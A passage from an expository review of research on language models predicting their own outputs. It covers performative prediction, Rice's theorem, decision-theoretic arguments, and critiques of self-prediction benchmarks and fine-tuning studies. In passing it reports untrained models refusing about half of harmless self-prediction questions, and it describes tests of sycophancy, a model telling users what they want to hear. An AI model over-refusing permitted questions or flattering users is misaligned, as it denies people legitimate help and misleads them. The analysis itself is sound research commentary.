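Fine-tuning a model to predict itself creates a related difficulty, since it may also change the behaviour. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded this field, study predictive models whose use changes the data they are supposed to fit. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining on fresh data brings the parameters $\theta$ closer to a stable point $\theta_{PS}$ under certain conditions. After $k$ rounds,

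$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k\|\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\|$$

Retraining converges if $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, where $\epsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\beta$ how strongly the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training reduces) responds to a change in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a language model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) derives stability differently, for any learning procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

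A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce loss. It can learn the current pattern, or it can steer people or data towards a pattern that is easier to predict. Likewise, a model fine-tuned on its own behaviour could improve its prediction score by behaving more uniformly, without learning anything new about how it used to behave.

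Asking for the forecast in a separate conversation makes $b$ flat, because the run never contains the forecast. The agent may still react to a forecast it has not seen. An agent told to work out what it would have predicted, and then do the opposite, can make a forecast by another copy of the same model wrong if it works out that forecast correctly.

### Computation and cost

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, sets a limit on predicting software, and its proof also uses a contrarian program. The theorem is about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs "yes". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

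To see why, suppose such a method existed. A programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code. If the result is that the program has the property, the program then behaves like one that lacks it, and vice versa. The result is wrong in both cases, so the method cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs when there is no limit on how long they run. Many individual programs are still easy to predict, and a run of bounded length can always be predicted by carrying it out. If a model may write at most 10,000 tokens and its sampling is deterministic, one run is enough to find out what it will do. If sampling is random, it takes repeated runs to estimate how likely each behaviour is. Whether an agent will ever delete a database could be undecidable for an idealised agent with unlimited time and memory, but whether it will do so within 50 steps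 is decidable if the environment can also be simulated.

Computing time still limits prediction. A time-bounded version of the same argument, used to prove the time hierarchy theorem, shows that no method much faster than running the program is right about every program. A language model faces this limit when it has to forecast the result of long reasoning in a short reply. Take a hypothetical model with 80 layers of computation that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Because each token depends on those before it, information can pass through 400,000 layers in succession, compared with 80 in a one-token forecast without reasoning.

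A short reply can correctly predict the result of longer reasoning if that result follows a simple rule. For example, the product of 48,213 and 7,906 must be even because 7,906 is even, but finding its middle digit takes much more work. Similarly, a model that refuses every request for weapon designs can predict a refusal from the topic alone, but its answer to a finely balanced ethical dilemma may depend on the details of its reasoning.

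Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, argue that language models have difficulty predicting their own responses because they cannot run themselves internally to see what they would output, so they have to estimate. In contrast, a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can simulate any machine from its description, including itself. In the paper's example, a user called Annie asks a model how it would respond to "Hi, my name is Eliza". The model may misread this as Annie wanting a new name, or it may understand the question but predict the wrong greeting. Most of the 15 models they tested did poorly, and they suggest that the limitation is fundamental.

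The argument is strongest for an immediate reply. A model that can reason aloud can first write the greeting it would give Eliza, using the same network that would produce the real one, and then describe it. This rehearsal is imperfect because Annie's question is still in the context and may affect the greeting. If the model would reason for several pages before giving the real answer, the rehearsal has to include that reasoning too.

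A developer can also give the model a tool that runs a copy of it on the quoted prompt. Ezra and colleagues warn that this could create an endless loop in which each copy calls another. They suggest letting each model run only smaller models, which developers could train to predict the larger one. A cap on nested calls would also stop the loop.

With such a tool, self-execution is possible, but the forecast takes at least as much computation as a run. One run may also be too few for a good forecast. If a model does something 60% of the time, a single run of an exact copy will match the next real run only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), whereas always forecasting the more common behaviour would be right 60% of the time.

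### Why long trajectories are hard to predict exactly

Even small uncertainties make an exact trajectory hard to forecast. Suppose that at every step an agent's most likely action has a probability of 95%, whatever happened earlier. The chance that it takes the most likely action at all 20 steps is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If each step an agent takes is about 95% predictable, a forecaster without advance knowledge of the random draws has at most about a 0.6% chance of predicting 100 steps exactly. For a forecaster to predict 20 steps exactly 90% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.5% predictable.

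The figure of 36% depends on all steps being equally predictable. Suppose that 80% of tasks are routine, with every step fully predictable, while each step of the other 20% is only 75% predictable. The average per step is still 95%, but a forecaster would get the exact path right about 80% of the time, because it would predict almost every path correctly on the routine tasks and almost none on the others. A researcher can therefore infer little about accuracy on whole trajectories from the average accuracy per step without also knowing how the errors are distributed.

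A coarse outcome can be much easier to predict than the path. In the first example the agent departs from the most likely action once per task on average. If each departure has an independent 10% chance of ruining the task, the agent succeeds about 90% of the time:

$$(1-0.05\times0.10)^{20}\approx0.90$$

How predictable the outcome is depends as much on how much deviation the task allows as on how consistently the agent behaves. A coding agent may open files in an unexpected order, or write a different but equally good fix, and still pass the tests. But if any deviation ruins the task, the agent succeeds 36% of the time, so the best yes-or-no forecast is failure, which is right 64% of the time.

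### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is currently choosing between, even if nobody announces a forecast and the computation is easy. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended it in several later works with the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One of their arguments is that such probabilities have no use in the decision. In the simplest version of decision theory, an agent compares options by expected utility, weighting the value $U$ of act $a$ in each state of the world $s$ by the probability of that state:

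$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The probability that the agent will choose $a$ does not appear anywhere. Believing that it will probably choose porridge gives the agent no reason to choose it.

Another argument concerns the way decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities, which is by the prices she would pay for bets. Suppose she prefers prunes to porridge by an amount worth \$1, and someone offers her a ticket that pays \$10 if she eats porridge. She should buy it at any price below \$9 and then eat porridge. She should buy a ticket that pays \$10 if she eats prunes at any price below \$10. Read as probabilities, these prices give 0.9 for porridge and 1.0 for prunes, which add up to 1.9. The prices measure how much the bet would change her choice rather than how likely she thought each option was beforehand.

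Levi also argued that an agent certain of its own rationality would give zero probability to every option it judged inferior. It would then no longer regard those options as open, and would have nothing left to deliberate about.

James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied separately in 2002. Joyce agreed that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying a choice, but he denied that this makes them impossible. He argued that the betting argument relies on a faulty account of how to measure belief. A bet that changes someone's behaviour is a poor measure of what she believed before it was offered, but she may still have had a definite belief. Joyce also thinks such beliefs are needed to explain how decisions cause actions. As an agent makes up its mind, its belief that it will do something helps to bring the act about, so the belief can be self-fulfilling. Either "I will have porridge"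 or "I will have prunes" could therefore be an accurate forecast, depending on which one the agent settles on.

Rabinowicz examined the arguments from betting and from uselessness, and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. The argument from uselessness is a weak reason to rule out all self-prediction during deliberation, because a probability that does not help with the present choice may help with another. For example, someone who thinks she will probably accept a job abroad has reason to check her passport before she decides.

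Levi's objection applies only to an agent predicting the choice it is now making, not to onlookers predicting that choice or to an agent predicting decisions it will face later. Even if Levi is right, his argument does not rule out a language model forecasting what it would choose in another conversation, because the model is not making that choice when it forecasts. The argument would be relevant if a model wrote "I will probably pick option A" halfway through its reasoning about which option to pick. Whether or not that sentence expresses a belief, it stays in the model's context and may affect the choice.

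## Experiments that ask a model about its next answer

The simplest self-prediction tests concern answers of a few words. Rudolf Laine and colleagues included one in the Situational Awareness Dataset, presented in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024). Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and most of the dataset tests other parts of it, such as whether a model can recognise its own writing. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), several models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at predicting their outputs when Laine and colleagues phrased the question as a hypothetical. Binder and colleagues later reported a lower result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.26 on the dataset's Predict Tokens task, compared with 0.47 overall.

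### Training a model on its own answers

Binder and colleagues' study is the most detailed of these experiments. They ran their two-conversation test without chain of thought and recorded each answer to the original prompt (the "object-level prompt") at temperature 0. They asked about properties of the answer such as its first, second or third character or word, whether it began with a vowel, and whether it favoured the option that made more money.

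Binder and colleagues drew their training examples from six sets of prompts: sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries and of colours, school science questions, and dilemmas about wealth and about power. They tested on six others: sentences from stories, sequences of animals and of English words, dilemmas about short-term reward and about survival, and MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The questions asked about the same properties of the model's answers in training and testing. For example, a model might learn to give the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be asked for the second character of the next animal it would name. The test therefore measures whether the ability carries over to new prompts, but not to new kinds of question.

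The 30,000 training examples paired hypothetical questions with correct replies about the model's own behaviour. After this fine-tuning, accuracy on the test prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and from 16.3% to 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Before training, the models had done about as well as the base-rate predictor. The averages cover very different questions, as these accuracies before and after training show:

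| Property of the answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
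| Takes a described ethical stance | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
| Is among the named options | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

Trained GPT-4o's 49.8% on the second character is more impressive than its 74.4% on the vowel question, because the vowel question has only two possible answers. The model beat the base-rate predictor on some properties but not on the third word.

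Some of the improvement may come only from fewer refusals. Refusals counted as mistakes, which may be why untrained GPT-4o scored only 40% on a question with two possible answers. The untrained models refused roughly half the questions. A model that did the same and got two-thirds of the rest right would score 33%, about the same as GPT-4o before training.

A control experiment suggests that training on self-prediction did more than make the model familiar with the question format. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks, with worked examples in each prompt, so that it could learn the format without needing any self-knowledge. On Predict Tokens, a task much like the self-prediction training questions, this copy still scored 0.26, while the copy trained on self-prediction scored 0.41. On the Situational Awareness Dataset as a whole, the two copies scored about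 the same, at 0.49 and 0.48.

The training also improved predictions of how often a model gives each answer, even though the examples contained only the answer at temperature 0. For the second character, the mean absolute deviation between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points for Llama and from 18.3 to 12.5 for GPT-4o. On questions of ethical stance, it fell from 45.6 to 6.9 for GPT-4o, but Llama did not improve (24.8 before and 25.3 after).

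Fine-tuning could also have raised the scores by making the models' behaviour more uniform. Binder and colleagues checked this by resampling prompts so that behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, and they report that their results held. But the figures they published for this check come from a different experiment, in which they fine-tuned a trained model again to change its behaviour, so the figures are weaker evidence about the original gains.

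In 2026 Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour and found similar limits. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the gains did not transfer broadly to other behaviours or to more general questions. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### Why longer answers are harder

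After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Accuracy on characters fell more gradually, from 58.4% for the first to 49.3% for the second and 38.7% for the third. The other models that Binder and colleagues trained showed the same decline. Later words are probably harder for any predictor, since many answers open with the same few words and then diverge.

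In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own much longer answers: the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story, the number of words in an explanation, and whether a film review would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than the base-rate predictor, and the researchers left these properties out of the main study.

Some of these failures are less informative than others. One length question was about a short paragraph explaining photosynthesis, with the choices 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20, and more than 20. Almost any such paragraph has more than 20 words, so always choosing the last option would be nearly perfect, and no forecaster could do noticeably better.

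Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict short answers by self-simulation, which means internally working out what they would write and then deriving the property they were asked about. In their example, a model predicting the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" would compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and "u" in its later layers, before writing anything. This would explain why long answers are hard to predict. To find a name that first appears forty words into a story, the model would have to simulate all the preceding text in a computation that normally produces one token. The models had to reply without a chain of thought, so these scores are little evidence of how well a model can forecast when it is free to reason.

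The evidence for self-simulation is indirect, and the researchers present it as speculation. One pattern in their results fits the idea that a model first works out its answer and then extracts the property it was asked about. After training, GPT-4o and Llama correctly predicted their first word slightly more often than their first character (61.6% against 58.4% for GPT-4o, and 67.3% against 63.7% for Llama), even though knowing the word is enough to know the character. If the two questions covered similar prompts, the models must sometimes have found the right word and then failed to extract its first character. But GPT-4 did worse on the word (41.6%) than on the character (62.1%). A model could also learn to associate kinds of prompt directly with properties of the answer, without simulating the answer.

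The failures on long answers may occur because the information exists inside the model but does not reach its reply, or because the answer is not yet determined when the model is asked about it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the first explanation for response length. They trained small networks called probes on the internal states of open models, such as Llama-3-8B, after the model had read a prompt but before it wrote anything. For models tuned to follow instructions, the probes' estimates correlated strongly with the length of the eventual response. When the models were asked for their own estimates, those from untuned models had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and those from most tuned models were only slightly better.

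A probe can succeed without detecting a plan, because it may only have picked up the type of request. A request for an essay, for example, usually gets a longer response than a request for a definition. Even so, the models' estimates failed to use information available inside the network. Other probes did better than chance at identifying which animal a story would feature, so some content is also predictable from the internal state before the story starts.

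Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found limited planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some models had internal features for a coming word, such as "accountant", and these features led them to write "an" instead of "a" before it. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. If the same is true of stories, a model asked to predict a character's name may not yet represent that name anywhere in its network.

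### Associations, refusals and difficulty

Ezra and colleagues argue that models cannot run themselves internally. In August 2025 they released the Self-Execution Benchmark, which tests how well models can predict their own responses anyway. It has three tasks, and the researchers put the score for guessing at 50% on each. They tested 15 models, from small open ones to the leading systems of early 2025.

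In the association task, each model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it saw a set of option words and predicted which were on its list. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 63%. All the models predicted far too many matches. Because most of the option words were not on the lists, always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. If 30% of the options had been on the lists, for example, that strategy would have scored 70%, and even o4-mini would have had negative skill.

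The refusal task uses about 1,000 questions, some harmless and others that models are supposed to decline. The model predicts whether it will answer, responds to the question in a second session, and judges in a third whether its response provided an answer. Nearly all the models erred mainly by predicting a refusal and then judging that they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32%, where random guessing would score about 50%. This suggests either that many of its replies were badly formatted, which counted as wrong, or that it usually predicted the opposite of what happened. Some of the errors may also be in the model's judgement of its own response rather than in its prediction.

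In the difficulty task, the model sees four MMLU questions with their correct answers and ranks them from easiest to hardest for it to answer. The actual ranking puts the questions it answered correctly ahead of those it got wrong, and orders the questions within each group by the number of tokens it used. The score is the share of question pairs the model puts in the right order. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Models trained to reason before answering did no better than comparable models without that training (68.3% versus 68.7% on average), although they answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% versus 80.1%).

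For a strong model, this is mostly a test of predicting response length. If a model gets 88% of questions right and its errors are independent, it will get all four in a group right about 60% of the time. In those cases, the ranking depends entirely on token counts. Token counts vary from run to run, so even a perfect forecaster would make some mistakes. A predictor based only on the fact that mathematics takes more words than geography might also do well, but the researchers did not test one.

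o4-mini had the highest average score over the three tasks, 73%, and only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also exceeded two-thirds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50%, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 58%. Larger models were therefore not consistently better, but average score did correlate with general ability. The correlation was 0.59, which Ezra and colleagues call "not very high". With only 15 models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

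Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France, said it might pick Berlin, and then answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which fruits are true berries and also got it right. The models could have met the request by multiplying two large primes and asking for digits of the factors, which is easy to set and very hard to solve, but none tried anything like this.

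### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* introduced Introspect-Bench in 2026, which tests newer models on four tasks. In two of them, the model predicts its own output, either a particular word of its answer to a creative-writing prompt or the choice it will make after reasoning about an ethical dilemma.

In the other two tasks, the model or a copy of it works backwards from existing text. In one, the model sees a response it wrote and identifies which of several similar prompts produced it. In the other, the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy guesses the word. Both tasks may draw on the model's knowledge of its own habits, but neither requires it to predict what it will do.

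| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a particular word | 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) | 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Predict the choice after reasoning | 54.1% (Hermes 4 405B) | 70.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Identify the original prompt | 36.3% (Hermes 4 405B) | 60.7% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Guess the word from clues | 91.0% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 99.2% (GPT-4o) |

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average score over the four tasks, 66.9%, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B with 66.7%. Grok's lead came mainly from identifying prompts, which is not self-prediction. The clue task hardly separates the models, since all of them scored above 90%.

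The percentages are difficult to interpret on their own. The main text describes five candidate prompts, which makes the chance score 20%, but the prompt in the appendix lists three, which makes it 33%. A score of 42% would be about twice chance with five candidates but only modestly above chance with three. The paper also does not explain how it converts the dilemma task's comparison of probability distributions into a percentage.

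The scores may also measure more than self-prediction. Besides the ten named models, the results include a row called "Self Introspection", which averages 64.2%. The mean of the ten models' averages is 63.4%, so the extra row is not their mean. Each named row may average a model's predictions about several models, while the extra row collects the cases where models predicted themselves. If so, the 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B does not measure how well it predicts its own next words.

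Another weakness of the word task is that a model asked to predict its first word can be right simply by starting to answer. GPT-4o scored 55.8% on the word task without fine-tuning. In earlier tests by Binder and colleagues, it scored 41.5% on the first word and 7.4% on the third. The two experiments used different writing prompts and reply formats, so the higher score is not evidence that the model's self-knowledge improved.

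### GPT-5.2 and the outcome of its own reasoning

Introspect-Bench's most interesting result comes from testing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on ethical dilemmas. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 dilemmas, each combining a moral conflict (such as loyalty against truth), a relationship, a setting and a complication. They kept the 196 on which three judge models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, disagreed by more than a set amount. GPT-5.2 worked through each dilemma step by step, then stated how likely it was to take each of two actions. The behaviour to predict is $p$, its average answer over ten runs.

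GPT-5.2 also answered each dilemma in two ways without step-by-step reasoning. Under the direct prompt, it gave its own probabilities immediately, $p^*$. Under the introspective prompt, it predicted the probabilities that its "future self" would state after reasoning, $p'$. The researchers compared the two using KL divergence, where lower is better, and found that on average

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') < D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

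GPT-5.2's predictions of its reasoned answer were much closer to that answer than its immediate opinion was. The researchers conclude that this "definitively" shows that models have access to their long-term behaviour without simulating it.

This conclusion is too strong, because the introspective prompt also describes detailed, step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model". Those words may lead GPT-5.2 to consider more sides of the dilemma and predict a more moderate answer. If reasoning also makes its actual answers more moderate, the predictions will agree with them even if the model doesn't know what it is going to decide.

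Moderate answers can score much better than extreme ones on KL divergence, where lower is better. Suppose GPT-5.2 immediately gives action A 90%, then gives it 60% after reasoning. The immediate answer has a divergence of 0.31, while a reply of 50% has a divergence of 0.02, even though it contains no information about the dilemma. But if the reasoned answer is also 90%, the reply of 50% has a divergence of 0.37 and the immediate answer has none. Moderation can therefore explain the result only if GPT-5.2's reasoned answers tend to be less extreme than its immediate ones. The way the researchers selected dilemmas does not show whether they are, because disagreement among the three judges does not show how undecided GPT-5.2 was.

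The experiment lacked three controls. A simple one would be a fixed reply of 50%. A better one would tell the model to weigh the dilemma from several sides and answer immediately, without mentioning its future self. A third would ask what a different AI model would decide after careful reasoning. If either of the last two did as well as the introspective prompt, the reference to the model's own future would add nothing.

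The paper gives two versions of the direct prompt, and one may serve as a partial control. The first version asks only for probabilities, while the second begins by telling the model to "think carefully through the scenario". If GPT-5.2 received the second version, a general instruction to be careful was not enough to produce the effect, but the more detailed description of reasoning could still have been responsible. The behaviour being predicted is itself a stated probability, so the experiment also does not show whether GPT-5.2 could predict an action it would take.

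### The attention analysis

The same researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internal computation they could inspect. They used the logit lens, which estimates what answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In their example, the answers under the direct and introspective prompts diverged at layer 60. A model's attention determines how much information it takes from each earlier token. At that layer, attention from the last token was spread more widely under the introspective prompt, a pattern the researchers call attention diffusion. The pattern appeared across the dilemmas, with an average difference of 0.53 in entropy, a measure of spread.

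They then replaced the attention pattern from the direct run with the one from the introspective run. This produced 23.9% of the shift between the two answers, which is evidence that attention at this layer affects the answer, but the rest of the shift must come from something else.

Some of the extra spread may come from prompt length. In the version printed in full, the introspective instructions are about 40 words longer than the direct ones. If attention were spread evenly, adding 40 words to a 200-word prompt would raise its entropy by $\ln(240/200) \approx 0.18$, about a third of the reported difference. Real attention is uneven, so this is only a rough estimate, but a direct prompt of the same length would have controlled for this effect.

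The researchers conjecture that wider attention leads to "a more careful and broad analysis of the ethical dilemma", as a chain of thought would. This conjecture resembles the alternative explanation of the GPT-5.2 result, since a model can analyse a dilemma more broadly without representing its future decision. The replacement experiment also measured how far the answer moved, not whether it moved closer to what Qwen3-32B would decide after reasoning.

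Another experiment tested whether self-prediction can arise from ordinary training. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that particular words came first or second in its answers. When they then asked it what its first or second word would be, a question not in the training data, it gave the trained words more often than before. This may be simple self-prediction, but the training could also have made the model more likely to produce a trained word whenever the associated question appeared in the prompt. The researchers restricted its replies to the 50 words used in training, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Asking for a property of the word, such as its second letter, would have been a better test.

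## Experiments that compare self-prediction with prediction by others

A model can forecast its own answers well without using any special information about itself. It may have learned from its training data how chatbots usually behave, or it may be using a pattern in the prompt that any reader could notice. Researchers try to rule this out with cross-prediction, in which a different model makes the same forecasts. If a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model that has learned from the same behaviour, it may have access to information the other model lacks, which researchers call privileged access.

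Comparing a model's self-predictions with an outsider's predictions is fair only if the outsider is as capable and as well informed as the model. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, using forecasts of whether a model would answer factual questions correctly. The models were about as capable as GPT-3, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

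### Two models trained on the same answers

After fine-tuning each model to predict itself, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a second model to predict the first. The second model got the same number and mix of examples in the same wording, so GPT-4o learned Llama's answers from prompts that addressed GPT-4o as "you". The researchers collected those answers after Llama's self-prediction training, which had slightly changed its behaviour. The outsider therefore learned from the same version of Llama that it would have to predict. On new sets of prompts, the accuracies were:

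| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model won on its own behaviour. Testing in both directions matters because one model may simply be a better forecaster, or one may be easier to forecast. Suppose that predictor $i$'s score on target $j$ is the sum of the predictor's general skill $a_i$, the target's predictability $b_j$ and a bonus $\delta$ for predicting oneself:

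$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]$$

Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions cancels everything except the bonus:

$$2\delta = 48.5 + 49.4 - 31.8 - 36.6 = 29.5$$

The bonus is therefore about 15 percentage points. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than outsiders did, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The researchers also think it unlikely that each model had already memorised facts about itself, because the models did little or no better than the base-rate predictor before fine-tuning.

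The advantage of self-prediction also appeared in forecasts of whole distributions. For the second letter of the next animal in a sequence, Llama's mean absolute deviation was 8.7 points after self-prediction training but 21.3 after cross-prediction training. Both kinds of training can teach a model something about frequencies, even from examples at temperature 0, because similar prompts often have different answers, so this should not by itself explain the gap. However, the cross-trained Llama was apparently predicting GPT-4o. If so, the two figures are for different targets, and some of the gap may come from GPT-4o being harder to predict.

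### Changing the behaviour

A model could also predict itself well by memorising a description of itself during fine-tuning. Binder and colleagues tested this by changing the model's behaviour and checking whether its predictions changed too. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions among them. In their illustration, the original model continues "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia", and the altered model with "China". If the altered model is asked what the second letter of its answer would be, "h" matches its new behaviour and "o" its old.

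On new prompts where the behaviour had changed, the altered model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The predictions followed the change without any training on new predictions, which is hard to explain if the model was only repeating a memorised self-description.

As the researchers say, the result is only indirect evidence of privileged access, because the test did not include another model predicting the first one's behaviour. They reason that a different model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. But such a model might learn that the answers now resemble Claude's and use that to predict some of the changes. The second round of fine-tuning may also have made Claude-like words more likely in any context, including replies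 to hypothetical questions.

### Where the advantage disappears

The self-prediction advantage did not extend to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% base rate, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy.

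Llama's score is good evidence that it can predict its own behaviour, but it isn't evidence of privileged access. Whether a model gives way may depend mostly on things an outsider can also see, such as how hard the question is. The tasks on which the researchers succeeded, such as continuing a list of animals, depend more on the habits of the particular model. Those habits are harder for outsiders to learn, but they matter much less to anyone deciding whether to trust a model.

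Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction on a related task, predicting how likely an edit to the prompt is to change the answer. They fine-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families on this task and had each predict both itself and the other. The stronger Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Self-prediction did have an advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on general ability as on whose behaviour a model is predicting.

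Llama may still have had private information about itself even though Qwen won. In the formula above, an outsider wins whenever its lead in general skill exceeds the bonus $\delta$, even if the bonus is positive. The result does suggest that any such information helped prediction less than Qwen's extra ability did. An evaluator who only wants an accurate forecast may therefore do better to use a stronger model that has learned from the agent's record.

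### Similarity as an alternative explanation

GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that this could produce a self-prediction advantage without any introspection. Similar models predict each other better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Adding similarity to the formula shows the problem:

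$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j) + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[i=j]$$

If a model's similarity to itself is 1, the 15 points calculated above equal $\delta + \lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}(i,j))$. Testing a single pair of models cannot separate the real self-advantage, $\delta$, from the effect of the outsider's dissimilarity to the model. The best outsider would be almost identical to the model it predicts, which would make the second term close to zero.

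Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were unrelated, some belonged to the same family, and some were versions of the same OLMo model, from the Allen Institute for AI, that differed only in their random starting point. Each model judged pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature. The researchers measured its preference directly, from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

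$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked models questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly each model favoured each reply. For every pair of models, they computed the correlation between one model's replies and the other's sentence probabilities. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's replies should correlate more strongly with its own sentence probabilities than with those of a nearly identical model.

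On the 294 sentence pairs where at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, a model's replies correlated no more closely with its own probabilities than with those of its near twins or other members of its family. The correlation was significantly lower only with unrelated models, by about 0.03. After the researchers controlled for similarity, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was slightly lower than expected. All the correlations were weak, at 0.25 or below. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two words to continue a text, gave the same pattern for Wikipedia passages, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

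These results do not rule out the kind of self-prediction that Binder and colleagues studied. The question of which sentence is better English is about the language, so a model could answer it from what it has read about grammar without using its own probabilities, even if it were able to use them. Song and colleagues also did no fine-tuning, and the models in the earlier study had little success without it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might give a different result.

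A further experiment could combine the two studies by fine-tuning one OLMo model to predict its own behaviour and training a nearly identical model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same examples. If both predicted equally well, their similarity would explain the self-prediction advantage. If the second model were far less accurate, that would be much stronger evidence of privileged access.

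Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could apparently work out from a sentence it had just written whether its temperature setting was high or low. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with two GPT and two Gemini models, and varied the style of the sentence as well as the temperature. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when told to write a factual sentence. When they judged sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, they did no better than guessing, and no better on their own sentences than on those of other models.

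This is good evidence against the original claim but little evidence about privileged access in general, because temperature affects only the sampling. The sampled text is the network's only source of information about the setting, and anyone else can read it too.

### Comparisons without fine-tuning

*Me, Myself, and π* also compared models' predictions of themselves with other models' predictions of them, but without fine-tuning. Across the four tasks of Introspect-Bench, models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them (p = 0.021).

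The p-value does not show how large the advantage is. If the "Self Introspection" row in the published results collects the cases where models predicted themselves, comparing it with the average of the ten named models gives a rough estimate:

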